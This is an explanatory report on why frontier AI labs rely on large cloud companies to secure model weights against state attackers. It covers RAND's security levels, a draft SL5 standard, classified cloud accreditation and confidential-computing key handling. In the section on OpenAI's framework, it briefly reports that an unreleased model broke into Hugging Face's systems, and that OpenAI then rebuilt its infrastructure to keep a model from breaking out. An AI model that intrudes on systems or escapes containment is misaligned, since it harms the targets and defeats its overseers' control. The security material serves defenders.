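# How Security Needs Tie Frontier AI Labs to Large Cloud Companies

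## What state-grade security asks of an AI lab

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what any model can do. The work takes data centers full of specialised chips, and two of the leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, get most of their computing from other companies. Their suppliers include Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the three largest cloud companies, known in the industry as hyperscalers. Google rents machines to other developers and also trains its own frontier models, in its own data centers, on chips it designs. Google is therefore an integrated developer, while OpenAI and Anthropic are independent labs.

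The usual explanation for AI labs' reliance on large cloud companies is that those companies have the chips and the money. Security may be another reason. A lab that wants to keep its models away from a foreign intelligence service needs guarded buildings, hardware it can trust and staff who have faced such an opponent before. The big cloud companies began assembling these years before the labs existed. The need for protection might therefore tie labs to their suppliers more tightly than the chip shortage does, and a company that owns everything from the chip to the building might have a security advantage that no company renting its infrastructure can match. Whether either is true depends first on what the protection consists of.

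### The thing worth stealing

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Training starts with meaningless numbers and repeatedly adjusts them slightly, using a vast body of text and other data, until the calculation they define gives useful answers. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Most of the vocabulary for protecting them comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and five colleagues, published by the American research organisation RAND.

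A government that steals a model's weights avoids the cost of the training run and of the data collection and research behind it. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (fragments of words) with the finished model. These figures are old, but the gap between them explains why a state would try to steal the weights. It would then need only chips to run the model and the model's architecture (the fixed plan of the calculation), which it may be able to infer from the weights.

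A stolen copy of a model's weights is also outside the developer's supervision. The developer's filters, logs and account bans run on its own servers, so they don't apply to a copy running elsewhere. The copy keeps any refusals the developer trained into the model, but someone who holds the weights can train them out. Nobody can recall a copy. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, arguably two, in which a model among the best of its time had leaked irreversibly.

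Model weights are hard to protect because they have to be in many places. During training they are spread across the memory of many chips, and the system saves copies at intervals in case something fails. The finished weights are kept in storage, and each group of servers that answers users' questions loads its own copy. RAND distinguished five settings that need protection: training, research on trained models, the lab's internal use, public access over the internet, and deployment at another organisation that runs the model itself. Public access is difficult to secure because customers expect the model to be online at all hours, so the lab can't simply disconnect it. The weights' size helps the defender a little, because terabytes take time to move. A strict cap on how fast data can leave a system may therefore give the lab time to notice a theft, but the experts RAND consulted disagreed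 sharply over whether such caps work without severely disrupting legitimate use.

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, copies abilities without taking the weights. Anthropic treated it as a separate area of harm in a September 2026 threat report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

### Five levels of attacker, five levels of defence

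RAND sorted attackers by the resources behind a single operation and defined a security level (SL) for each class. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker that the system should probably stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | A cloud provider's data center, multifactor login, best-effort encryption |
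| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a management system, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Central storage with few copies, software that lets staff use weights without copying them, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups, of a kind that top states can run more than 100 times a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing (hardware that shields data while the chip works on it), security staff with experience of intelligence agencies, four independent layers |
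| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network for stored weights, hardware and software only from in-house or extremely reliable sources, protection equal to that for Top Secret material, eight independent layers |

State-grade security means SL4 and SL5, which differ in kind from SL3. RAND listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from stolen passwords to bribery to armed break-in, and eight of them looked feasible for states but not for criminals or insiders. A state can also stockpile zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, so a defender has to assume that any given program will fail. For SL4, RAND therefore did not trust software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. It wanted the safeguards built into the machines, and noted that this might change how companies set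 up data centers. A competent security team can do much of the work up to SL3 with policies, code and discipline, but from SL4 on it matters a great deal who builds and runs the hardware.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the top level, that some of the equipment still needed developing, and that a lab would probably need help from the national security community. Ready-made products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A lab therefore could not have reached SL5 in 2024 just by signing with a big cloud company.

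The levels deserve some caution because they come from interviews with about thirty experts rather than from test attacks on real systems. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A lab that implemented every SL4 measure would have followed informed advice without showing that it could keep a state out.

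Others have since tried to turn the top level into something an engineer could build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), whose first revision was published in May 2026, adds 43 controls to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, and aims to protect against states by 2028 or 2029. It begins with facilities, hardware and workforce because those need years of planning. A lab cannot add them late with a software update, and a lab that rents its facilities will need the owner to start early too. The group behind the standard reflects this need. Its more than 50 participants include data center operators and chip providers as well as decision-makers from the labs, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Nevo himself has gone further and proposed a national sprint in the Institute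 for Progress' *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

Know-how, meaning the methods that make models better, falls largely outside all this. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to it. Know-how sits in documents, code and people's heads, and some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so even a perfectly secure data center would leave it exposed, whoever owned the building.

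### What the labs say they can withstand

Anthropic covers its most powerful models with protections it calls ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's 186-page document, puts criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies within the scope of these protections, and sophisticated insiders and states armed with new chains of zero-days outside it. That scope is close to RAND's SL3, except that SL3 also includes more sophisticated insiders. Until May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Since then, it has excluded sophisticated insiders generally, and anyone a state has compromised.

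Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also recommends stronger security across the industry, roughly in line with SL4, for any developer whose models could replace the rare experts needed to create new biological or chemical weapons, or could automate the work of top research teams. But Anthropic declines to commit to this unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. Its firm plans are more modest. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic hopes to stay "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights, which could still leave it vulnerable to state attackers.

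Anthropic's view of isolated networks, a central part of SL5, shifted during 2026. In May it doubted that they were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation reduces productivity, and it planned to put some systems that answer queries into isolated environments soon. The prototypes left out the matching physical security, so they provide evidence about how researchers might work under isolation but little evidence about whether a state could get in.

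OpenAI has told outsiders less about its security plans. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches "High" capability. A model that reaches "Critical" capability also needs them during development, so they must cover the training cluster. A critic writing in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* wished that the company had named the attackers it did and did not plan to withstand, as Anthropic had. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and another looked as if it might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI also rebuilt its research infrastructure so that one compromised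 workload cannot by itself open a path to the internet or to internal networks. The change was meant to stop a model from breaking out. It would also slow a human intruder, but OpenAI did not present it as a defence against states.

In the most sweeping public statement on the subject, Anthropic wrote in August that no frontier developer meets the standard of stopping state attackers who use novel exploits (relayed in the post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*). Taken at face value, that includes Google, which has its own chips and buildings. But Anthropic cannot see inside Google's defences, and because it misses the standard itself, it has some interest in believing that everyone else does too.

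### Who controls what in a rented data center

When a lab rents computing in the ordinary way, the provider generally controls the building, the hardware and the underlying software. It hires the guards, keeps the visitor log and decides who may open a cabinet. It buys the servers and chips and replaces them when they break. It also runs the machines' firmware, the network between them and usually a hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer among several tenants. The lab controls what runs on top of this. It decides which employees have accounts and what each may do, writes the code that trains and serves the model, and sets the rules for who can access the weights. The division varies by contract. In a "bare-metal" rental, the provider hands over whole machines without a hypervisor, and the lab is responsible for more of the stack.

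Anthropic's published controls fit this division closely. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls for weight security, including limits on outgoing bandwidth, two-person approval for access to the weights, hardware security keys, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. A cloud tenant can set up all ten, and none covers the physical security of the site or the security of the chips. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them, so outsiders can't easily judge how well they work. A lab that takes over the lower layers must also secure them, and in October 2026 Anthropic added goals for platform security and the physical security of data centers, citing the growth of its own data centers and bare-metal deployments.

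The division of security work between a cloud provider and its tenant explains how meeting RAND's higher security levels can make a lab dependent on the provider. A lab that rents servers can do much of what SL3 requires itself, such as managing accounts, requiring approvals and narrowing the interfaces to the weights. But the provider has to do a good part of what SL4 adds, because a tenant cannot fit a hardware limiter to the provider's network or keep phones and other devices away from its racks. The lab can only ask for these measures and check them as best it can. Relying on a provider also adds risk, since a cloud provider belongs to two groups that RAND counted among the ways in for attackers: suppliers of services and equipment, and vendors with access to information.

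### Two claims, and what would count as evidence

One claim, which can be called the dependence claim, is that the need to protect model weights against states pushes independent labs toward Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Another, the ownership claim, is that developers that own their chips and data centers gain a security advantage that keeps rivals out.

Labs depend on hyperscalers for reasons other than security, so their cloud contracts, though worth many billions of dollars, don't by themselves show that security adds to the dependence. A lab with nothing worth stealing would still need the chips, and a lab short of cash would still welcome an investor that owns data centers. Security adds to the dependence only if a lab whose weights needed no protection would pick a different supplier, get better terms, or find it easier to leave. Evidence of this would be a lab turning down cheaper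 machines from a neocloud (one of the newer, smaller companies that rent out AI computing) because the neocloud could not guard them, or staying with a provider because securing its weights elsewhere would take too long.

The ownership claim holds only if the owner is actually safer and rivals can't buy or build the same safety. RAND's SL5 list can support either side on the second condition. Its restriction on hardware suppliers favours a company that designs its own chips, but the list also allows an extremely reliable outside source. If such a source will sell to anyone, the company's advantage lasts only until rivals buy from it.

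*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists reasons to expect weight security to get harder. One is that new computing is coming online across several providers whose security is at uneven stages of maturity. This suggests that the lab takes capacity where it can find it and improves the security afterwards, rather than choosing suppliers for their security.

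## Renting a secure cluster and the people who guard it

The March 2026 draft of the SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues is a good guide to what a state-grade cluster has that an ordinary one lacks. They plan for an attacker with the capability of about 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. They want labs to be able to switch to this level of security within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if someone has already built the sites.

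### The parts of the cluster

The building rules come from ICD 705, the directive that US intelligence agencies follow for rooms holding their most sensitive information. Walls, floor and ceiling form a closed shell, normally without windows. People enter through interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind them, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. Shielding around the room keeps radio signals in, and the racks that process the weights get a second layer because a computer's electromagnetic emissions can reveal what it is processing. A lab can't add all this to a hall it shares with other customers, so it has to rent one that the provider built this way. Unlike an ordinary tenant's contract, the lab's would have to let it control who enters. Under the draft, anyone without the highest level of vetting needs an escort, including a supplier's repair technician, and at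 least two authorised people must be present at all times. The organisation's own security chief or site manager approves the room, whereas a government official does this when the information is classified.

The rules also cover places that a cloud company doesn't normally rent out. Every terminal connected to the isolated network has to be in a hardened room, so a lab with researchers in San Francisco would need hardened rooms there. This is the only item on the list that clearly requires a lab to have its own premises. The lab could instead move its researchers to the data center, but in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) thought this would be extremely hard because none of them want to live in the desert.

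Both companies have to vet staff. The draft sorts employees into five tiers by their access to the weights and to critical systems. All employees fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US security clearance form, and those in the top two tiers also have interviews. Screening is repeated every 13 to 18 months. According to the draft, private vetting has limits and companies may need government help, for example through classified contracts. A hyperscaler that runs classified regions already employs people with clearances and could assign some of them to a lab's hall, but this would not provide clearances for the lab's own researchers. Thiergart considered government clearance too slow for the AI industry, and pointed out that labs could not replace the many technical staff who are not US citizens.

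The network inside the hardened rooms has no connection to the outside world. It contains smaller "weight enclaves", the only places where a program can access the weights directly. Programmers can't write code interactively in an enclave, so they test and sign it elsewhere before sending it in. The provider can supply the physical isolation, but the lab has to reorganise its own research to work within it.

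Each enclave has to fit in a single facility, and no network line may directly join two of them. A lab that spread its work over several clouds would need a separate enclave in each and would have to move weights between them by courier, on encrypted drives. At this security level, renting capacity wherever it is available becomes expensive, and a supplier with one very large hardened site becomes more attractive. That supplier need not be a hyperscaler. The draft's acknowledgments list the security chief of Fluidstack, a neocloud, among its contributors.

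A hardware device caps how fast data can leave an enclave. The time needed to steal the weights is their size divided by the cap. If the weights fill two terabytes and the cap is one megabyte a second, copying them out would take about 23 days, while the same connection could carry roughly 250,000 tokens of ordinary text every second. At a tenth of that speed, the theft would take more than seven months. Compressing the weights reduces the time needed, and the method fails if the lab's legitimate output is nearly as large as the model. The provider has to install the device at the enclave's boundary, but the lab decides what to send through it. The lab can, for instance, remove a model's intermediate reasoning and send only the answer.

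The isolated network is for training, research and internal use, and has no publicly accessible components. A lab that sells a model to the public over the internet would need to keep a copy somewhere less protected. Thiergart left open whether a lab could answer queries at all at SL5. A hyperscaler's value as a sales channel for models therefore has little to do with its value as a host for this kind of cluster.

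The buyer of the equipment is mostly responsible for supply-chain checks. It writes security terms into the purchase contract, requires suppliers to pass them on to subcontractors, and inspects critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests. A tenant has no contract with the server maker, so it can only ask the provider to do this. Government contractors may also have access to better sources. The draft mentions the Trusted Foundry programme for chips, which private companies can use only when contracting for the government, and encryption devices certified by the National Security Agency. A cloud company with defence contracts might have an advantage, but the government would decide whether it could use these sources for a commercial tenant.

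Constant monitoring is the hardest part to divide. The provider sees the doors, racks and network, while the lab sees the accounts, the code and the use of the weights. Suppose the door log shows that an engineer has gone home, but the login record shows the same engineer at a console inside. Each record looks harmless alone, so someone has to compare them to notice the conflict. The draft calls for an insider-threat team that combines computer security, physical security, personnel and legal staff. In a rented building, the provider owns much of the evidence that team needs, so a tenant can run the team but has to buy access to the provider's logs.

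### Guards for hire

A hyperscaler's security staff can help a lab mostly with guarding and maintenance. They can patrol the site, escort technicians, replace failed parts, update firmware and look for intruders on a network much larger than any one tenant's. A lab could hire its own staff, but it would need enough people for every shift at every site and would have to vet them all first. Using the hyperscaler's staff saves time, which may be worth more to a fast-growing lab than the wages.

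The provider's staff can't decide which researcher may use which weights, because that depends on knowing what the research requires. A guard, or an analyst watching network traffic, has little chance of telling a legitimate experiment from the first step of a theft when both come from a valid account. The lab has to set its researchers' permissions, review the code that enters an enclave and watch for misuse by its own people. The draft requires two people to approve any operation on the weights, at least one of them a custodian from the most strictly vetted tier. A provider's employee could in principle be that custodian, but the lab would then hand over approval of operations on its weights, the decision it most needs to keep.

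The lab also has to protect its own know-how, and RAND found 44 ways an attacker could get it. Thiergart recalled that a Google engineer had stolen more than 500 documents on chip design. Google is widely seen as a leader in security, but its defences did not stop someone who already had access.

In the same talk, in May 2025, she guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. If she was about right, much of the work the labs still had to do then was on accounts, permissions and procedures, which no cloud company could have done for them.

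Relying on a cloud company's security staff also brings more people close to the weights. Cloud companies try to solve this by blocking their own staff's access. Amazon Web Services (AWS) promises "zero operator access" for the software that runs OpenAI's models in its government regions, according to its *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). AWS is describing its own product, and how far a customer can verify this promise depends on the hardware.

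### How a cloud region gets accredited

Classified government work is the clearest test of whether a lab can manage without a large cloud company, because the government sets the security standard and the lab can't deploy a system that hasn't met it.

The US government has several schemes for approving cloud services, depending on the data. FedRAMP covers unclassified data and has Low, Moderate and High levels. The Pentagon adds its own Impact Levels (IL). IL4 and IL5 cover sensitive unclassified data, and IL6 covers data classified up to Secret. Top Secret systems in the intelligence agencies follow another directive, ICD 503. Broadly, the provider documents its controls, assessors check them, and an authorising body (the Defense Information Systems Agency, for the Pentagon) grants an approval that many agencies can reuse. Each agency still decides for itself whether to use the service.

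An accredited cloud is useful to a lab because the cloud company can add services to a region the government has already approved. Each new service goes through its own review, but it runs in a building and on a network that the government has already accepted. *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025) describes this process at Microsoft. In September 2024 the government approved the service that offers OpenAI's models under the existing FedRAMP High authorisation for Azure Government, part of Microsoft's cloud, without having to accredit a new data center for OpenAI.

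AWS spent many years building its government regions, starting well before Anthropic was founded in 2021. It opened the first in 2011, won a $600 million contract with the CIA in 2013 and launched a Secret region in 2017, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026).

### How the models reached classified networks

Microsoft worked for about 18 months to put OpenAI's GPT-4 into its Top Secret cloud, which has no connection to the public internet, and announced the result in May 2024, according to Defense One's *'ChatGPT, plan my top-secret mission'* (2024). Users could query the model but could not train it on new data. DefenseScoop's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use* adds that this first deployment was only for testing. On 16 January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced approval for wider Top Secret use, covering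 26 products. Phillips reports that approval at IL6 came in February. The whole effort took more than two years, even though Microsoft already had a classified cloud to add the model to.

Anthropic relied on Palantir and Amazon. In November 2024 Palantir, a data-analysis firm with many defence customers, began offering Claude on its IL6 platform, which runs on AWS, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the two companies described themselves as among a limited number with that accreditation. Palantir is not a hyperscaler, so a smaller company can evidently obtain the approval, but Palantir did so on Amazon's infrastructure. By June 2025 Anthropic also had versions of Claude that could run in Top Secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*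 (2025).

It is a little unclear which company first deployed its models on classified networks, and when. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that Anthropic, which he runs, was the first frontier AI company to do so, and Anthropic dates its support for the military to June 2024. Microsoft had announced its GPT-4 deployment a month earlier. Both accounts can be true if a test doesn't count as a deployment, or if the GPT-4 deployment is credited to Microsoft and not to OpenAI. Approval also didn't guarantee use, since Scientific American reported in early 2026 that the tools of Anthropic's rivals were still not running on the military's classified networks, a year after Microsoft had permission to offer OpenAI's models there.

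In February 2026 the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, which had refused to allow unrestricted military use of Claude. OpenAI signed its own classified agreement at the end of the month. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the models run only in the cloud, that OpenAI operates their safety filters, and that OpenAI engineers with clearances work alongside the government. The lab took back some of the sensitive work but left the cluster to another company. In March it agreed to sell classified and unclassified access through AWS, Reuters reported. It could do so because it had changed its agreement with Microsoft the previous autumn, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI signs deal to sell AI models* (2026).

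AWS, which had provided Claude on classified systems, would now provide its replacement. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping models on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who use them takes much longer. The Pentagon had shifted at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models by mid-June, according to Roytburg's *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (2026). In September it expected to finish the classified part by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Later that month a court left Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts in place, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The seven months needed to replace Claude is still short compared with the time it takes to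 establish a classified cloud.

OpenAI has since gained its own authorisation for unclassified work. OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and its programming interface received FedRAMP Moderate authorisation in April 2026 through a new, faster process. FedRAMP had put ChatGPT Enterprise on a priority list. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that agencies could use GPT-5.6 this way by August. But OpenAI's published compliance table for government customers lists its own services only up to Moderate. For FedRAMP High and IL5, it lists only the versions that run in AWS's government cloud.

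Above that level OpenAI has a direct contract but, as far as its public announcements show, no accredited cloud. DW reported that in May 2026 the Pentagon made agreements covering its classified networks with companies that included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, AWS and Reflection, a startup that makes open models. Chowdhry (2026), in *U.S. War Department Announces AI Agreements With Eight Leading Technology Companies*, also lists Oracle, another cloud company, so the choice of hosts may be a little wider than Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A lab therefore no longer has to sell through its host, but it still needs one. Anthropic appears to have no independent route either, since it described its work on classified networks in terms of partners such as Palantir.

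### Accreditation protects the government's data

This evidence shows that labs depend on accredited clouds, but not necessarily to protect their weights. The government accredits a cloud region to keep its own secrets from leaking. In such a region, the model is just another piece of software, and the copy there is one of many. The lab trains its models and serves its other customers elsewhere, and an approval for Microsoft's Top Secret cloud is not evidence that the commercial data center where a lab keeps its newest model is secure.

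One reply is that a spy who can't get Secret documents out of an isolated network will also struggle to get two terabytes of weights out. Thiergart and colleagues evidently agree that protecting weights overlaps with protecting classified information, since they take their building rules from classified facilities and intend their complete standard to build on IL6. A provider that already meets IL6 would have less work to do to meet that standard.

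A provider that meets IL6 would still be far from meeting SL5. The enclaves, which cap outgoing data and ban unsigned code, come on top of the government baseline. The draft also tightens some existing rules. Standard rules for classified rooms call for physically protected cables only where traffic is unencrypted, while the draft calls for them on all traffic leaving the hardened zone from a weight enclave. IL6 also covers information only up to Secret, whereas RAND wanted protection equal to that for Top Secret material. Nobody can yet quantify the gap because the detailed comparison between IL6 and SL5 is still to come.

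The objection is right that an IL6 approval doesn't show that a cloud region could stop a state from stealing a lab's weights. It is less convincing as a criticism of the provider, which has built and staffed an isolated site and satisfied a demanding customer. A lab starting from nothing would have to learn to do all of that.

The classified route is weaker evidence for the dependence claim than it first appears. These customers' security rules require a lab to go through an accredited cloud, and would do so even if anyone could download its model. Better evidence would be a lab choosing to keep its main weights in an accredited region, or in a commercial copy of one, because it could not build the equivalent in time. No lab has announced such a choice.

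AWS now sells something close to what such a lab would need. Washington Technology reported that in June 2026 AWS opened a Secret-level cloud to defence contractors and research institutions for their own classified work. These organisations had historically built and maintained their own secure computing sites. AWS says the service cuts the wait for a classified environment from months to days, and Northrop Grumman was the first contractor to use it. AWS is also investing up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing capacity for its government regions, with a goal of 1.3 gigawatts. But a lab's commercial weights appear to fall outside the Secret-level service, because it is for classified workloads and the weights are not classified.

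## Secure hardware and who holds the keys

Confidential computing is an attempt to build machines that protect a lab's model weights from the staff of the cloud company it rents them from. Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but the machine has to decrypt them before the model can answer a question, because a chip can't multiply numbers it can't read. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights in a protected area of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, which even the machine's own operating system can't read.

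OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) put the idea first among six proposals. Most AI calculation happens on accelerators, chips built for the purpose, and the most common are NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs). OpenAI wanted each GPU to be able to prove that it was genuine and unmodified, and wanted weights to stay encrypted until they reached the GPU. Each chip would also have its own cryptographic identity, so that a lab could encrypt a model for particular GPUs only. The remaining proposals covered networks that can work offline, tighter physical security (including remote switches that isolate or wipe a data center), audits designed for AI, the use of AI in defence, and continued research with backup controls in case one fails. OpenAI said that a host's cloud engineers and data center technicians must not be able to reach the weights without authorisation,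 and neither must anyone who steals their credentials or recruits them. It also acknowledged that the GPU technology was immature and that older versions for ordinary processors had had vulnerabilities.

### From a locked file to an answer

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular), is the most complete public design for a lab's use of this hardware. It covers inference, which means running a finished model. To run a model on a server in another company's data center, the lab puts an encrypted copy of the weights in the host's storage. A thief who stole that copy couldn't use it without the key.

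When the server starts, the GPU has to prove its identity. NVIDIA burns a private signing key into each chip at the factory, and its certificate authority certifies the matching public key, as Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100* describes. The chip loads only firmware (its built-in software) that NVIDIA has signed. It then uses its private key to sign an attestation, a report describing its hardware and firmware. The server's CPU, its general-purpose processor, produces a similar report with fingerprints of the software on the machine. The lab has to trust both NVIDIA and the CPU's maker, Intel or AMD. Someone who stole one of their signing keys could forge the reports.

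The lab compares the reports with the values it expects. It can run this check itself or use a service such as NVIDIA's, which compares the reports with a list of known-good values. If it uses a service, it has to trust whoever runs the service and keeps the list. A match shows only that the expected program is running. If the host wrote that program, the code could contain a hidden way to copy the weights out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want both the lab and the host to be able to read the source code. The lab and the host would also each build the program separately and check that the results are identical, in case someone has tampered with the tools that turn the code into a working program.

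A key management service stores the key that decrypts the weights and controls who may use it. The program in the protected area creates a temporary pair of keys and puts the public one in its attestation. If the attestation passes, the service encrypts the weights' key with that public key and sends it to the program through the host, which can't decrypt it. The lab has to trust whoever controls the service, since they could also release the key to someone else.

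The program decrypts the weights in the CPU's protected area and encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU, which decrypts them in its private memory. Without this second encryption, a recording device on the connection between the two chips could capture the whole model. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU also shuts its debugging port in this mode and blocks access to customers' data through the controller that technicians use to manage a server remotely. The lab can't observe any of this directly, so it relies on the chip companies having built the isolation correctly.

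These steps normally happen once, at startup. After that, a user's question arrives encrypted and the answer leaves encrypted. In one version of the design, the host decrypts the question before passing it on, so the host can read the conversation but not the weights. In the other, only the protected area can decrypt the question. Either way, the lab has to trust that the program sends out answers and nothing else. A bug in how the program reads incoming questions could let an attacker run code inside the protected area, where the weights are decrypted.

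### Where to keep the key

The easiest place to keep the key is the host's key service. In AWS's version, the customer lists the fingerprints of approved software in a policy, and the service uses the key only for machines whose attestation matches, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*. But the host also runs this service, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a provider could bypass the policy and decrypt the weights. They also warn that an intruder who took over the lab's administrator account could edit the policy to gain access.

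A lab can avoid relying on its host's key service by running one on its own machine, perhaps in another company's cloud. It then has to protect the keys and the connection between the two sites, and write software to check attestations. AWS tells customers who use an outside key service that they must build this software themselves. Using the host's service is more convenient, since running an independent one requires security engineers, who are scarce.

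RAND's top two levels effectively rule out both arrangements, since they require the protected area to create the key and never let it out. This is awkward to build because some protected areas have no permanent storage. The key then has to stay in the encrypted memory of a machine that never switches off, and a power cut would erase it unless another protected machine had a copy. Whichever arrangement a lab chooses, the lab has to withdraw access from old versions of its program. Otherwise, an attacker who found a flaw in a retired version could start it again, pass the check and receive the key.

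A lab can also lose this choice when it sells through a host. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, rents out access to many companies' models. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* explains that these models run only in an account that Amazon owns and the model's developer can't enter. This prevents the developer from seeing customers' questions, but it also leaves the developer with few ways to check for itself how Amazon guards that copy of the weights.

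### What each company's hardware covers

NVIDIA builds its protection into the accelerator. On its Hopper generation, a customer can combine eight GPUs into one protected machine, but data travels between those GPUs unencrypted. The later Blackwell generation encrypts the links between GPUs, also for up to eight. The newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a full rack, and VentureBeat reported that it encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA also makes those CPUs, so a lab would no longer have to trust a separate CPU company.

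Secure hardware no longer slows serving enough to be much of an objection. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance. In the tests behind that figure, on a Blackwell server running an open model with 397 billion parameters, throughput fell by between 1% and 7.5%, with the largest losses on short inputs. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) measured less than 1% of added delay in a prototype with a smaller model and long inputs. A lab short of chips would notice a 7.5% loss, but the loss is modest compared with the benefit of protecting the weights.

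Microsoft relies on NVIDIA's protection. According to Su, in *NVIDIA H100 GPUs in Microsoft Azure Confidential Virtual Machines*, it began a preview of confidential machines in November 2023, and Azure became the first cloud to offer them with H100s, NVIDIA's main Hopper chip. Su describes the product as suited to small and medium models, such as the speech recogniser Whisper. The machine described in Microsoft's *NCCads H100 v5 series* has one GPU with 94 gigabytes of memory, so a frontier lab couldn't run its largest model on it. A model of two terabytes would need at least 22 such GPUs, which would have to exchange data constantly over connections outside the protected area.

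Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a "hardened TPU platform" built on TPUs, Google's own accelerators. Google says the platform's privacy and security properties are comparable to those of a typical protected area. Administrators can't log in to these machines to run commands, and the checks on the machines' software rely on Google's Titan security chip. The surrounding CPUs use AMD's memory encryption. Google built the system to keep users' data private, such as when a Pixel phone sends a recording's transcript to the cloud for a summary. The paper covers serving models, not training them, and it doesn't present the platform as something a lab renting TPUs can use for its own weights.

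Amazon protects the whole machine using hardware and software outside the accelerator. Its Nitro system moves storage and networking onto separate Amazon-designed cards and runs a minimal hypervisor that nobody can log in to. AWS wrote in April 2024 that no employee could reach a customer's workload on these machines, including those with GPUs or Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Nitro's smaller protected areas, called enclaves, then worked only on the CPU, and AWS planned to extend Nitro's encrypted path to Trainium2 and Blackwell. In September 2025, AWS introduced attestation for whole machines, including those with AI chips (AWS, 2025). Before then, customers could set up a machine to shut out their own administrators but could not verify that a running machine had those settings.

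AWS's attestation covers the software, drivers and startup process of the rented machine. Its documentation does not describe a signing key inside each Trainium chip, like the one NVIDIA burns into its GPUs. AWS's product page for the newest generation, *Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers*, describes speed, memory and energy use but does not mention any security features of the chip.

| Hardware | Does the protection reach the accelerator? | Documented use | Whose hardware the lab must trust |
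|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper | Yes | Up to eight GPUs, with unencrypted links between them | NVIDIA, plus Intel or AMD |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | Yes | Up to eight GPUs, with encrypted links | NVIDIA, plus Intel or AMD |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | Yes | One rack of 72 GPUs | NVIDIA |
| Azure NCCads H100 v5 | Yes, through NVIDIA's chip | One GPU, for small and medium models | NVIDIA and AMD |
| Google's hardened TPU platform | Yes, by Google's description | Serving Google's own users | Google, plus AMD |
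| Amazon Nitro with Trainium | Nitro isolates the machine around it | Training and serving | Amazon |

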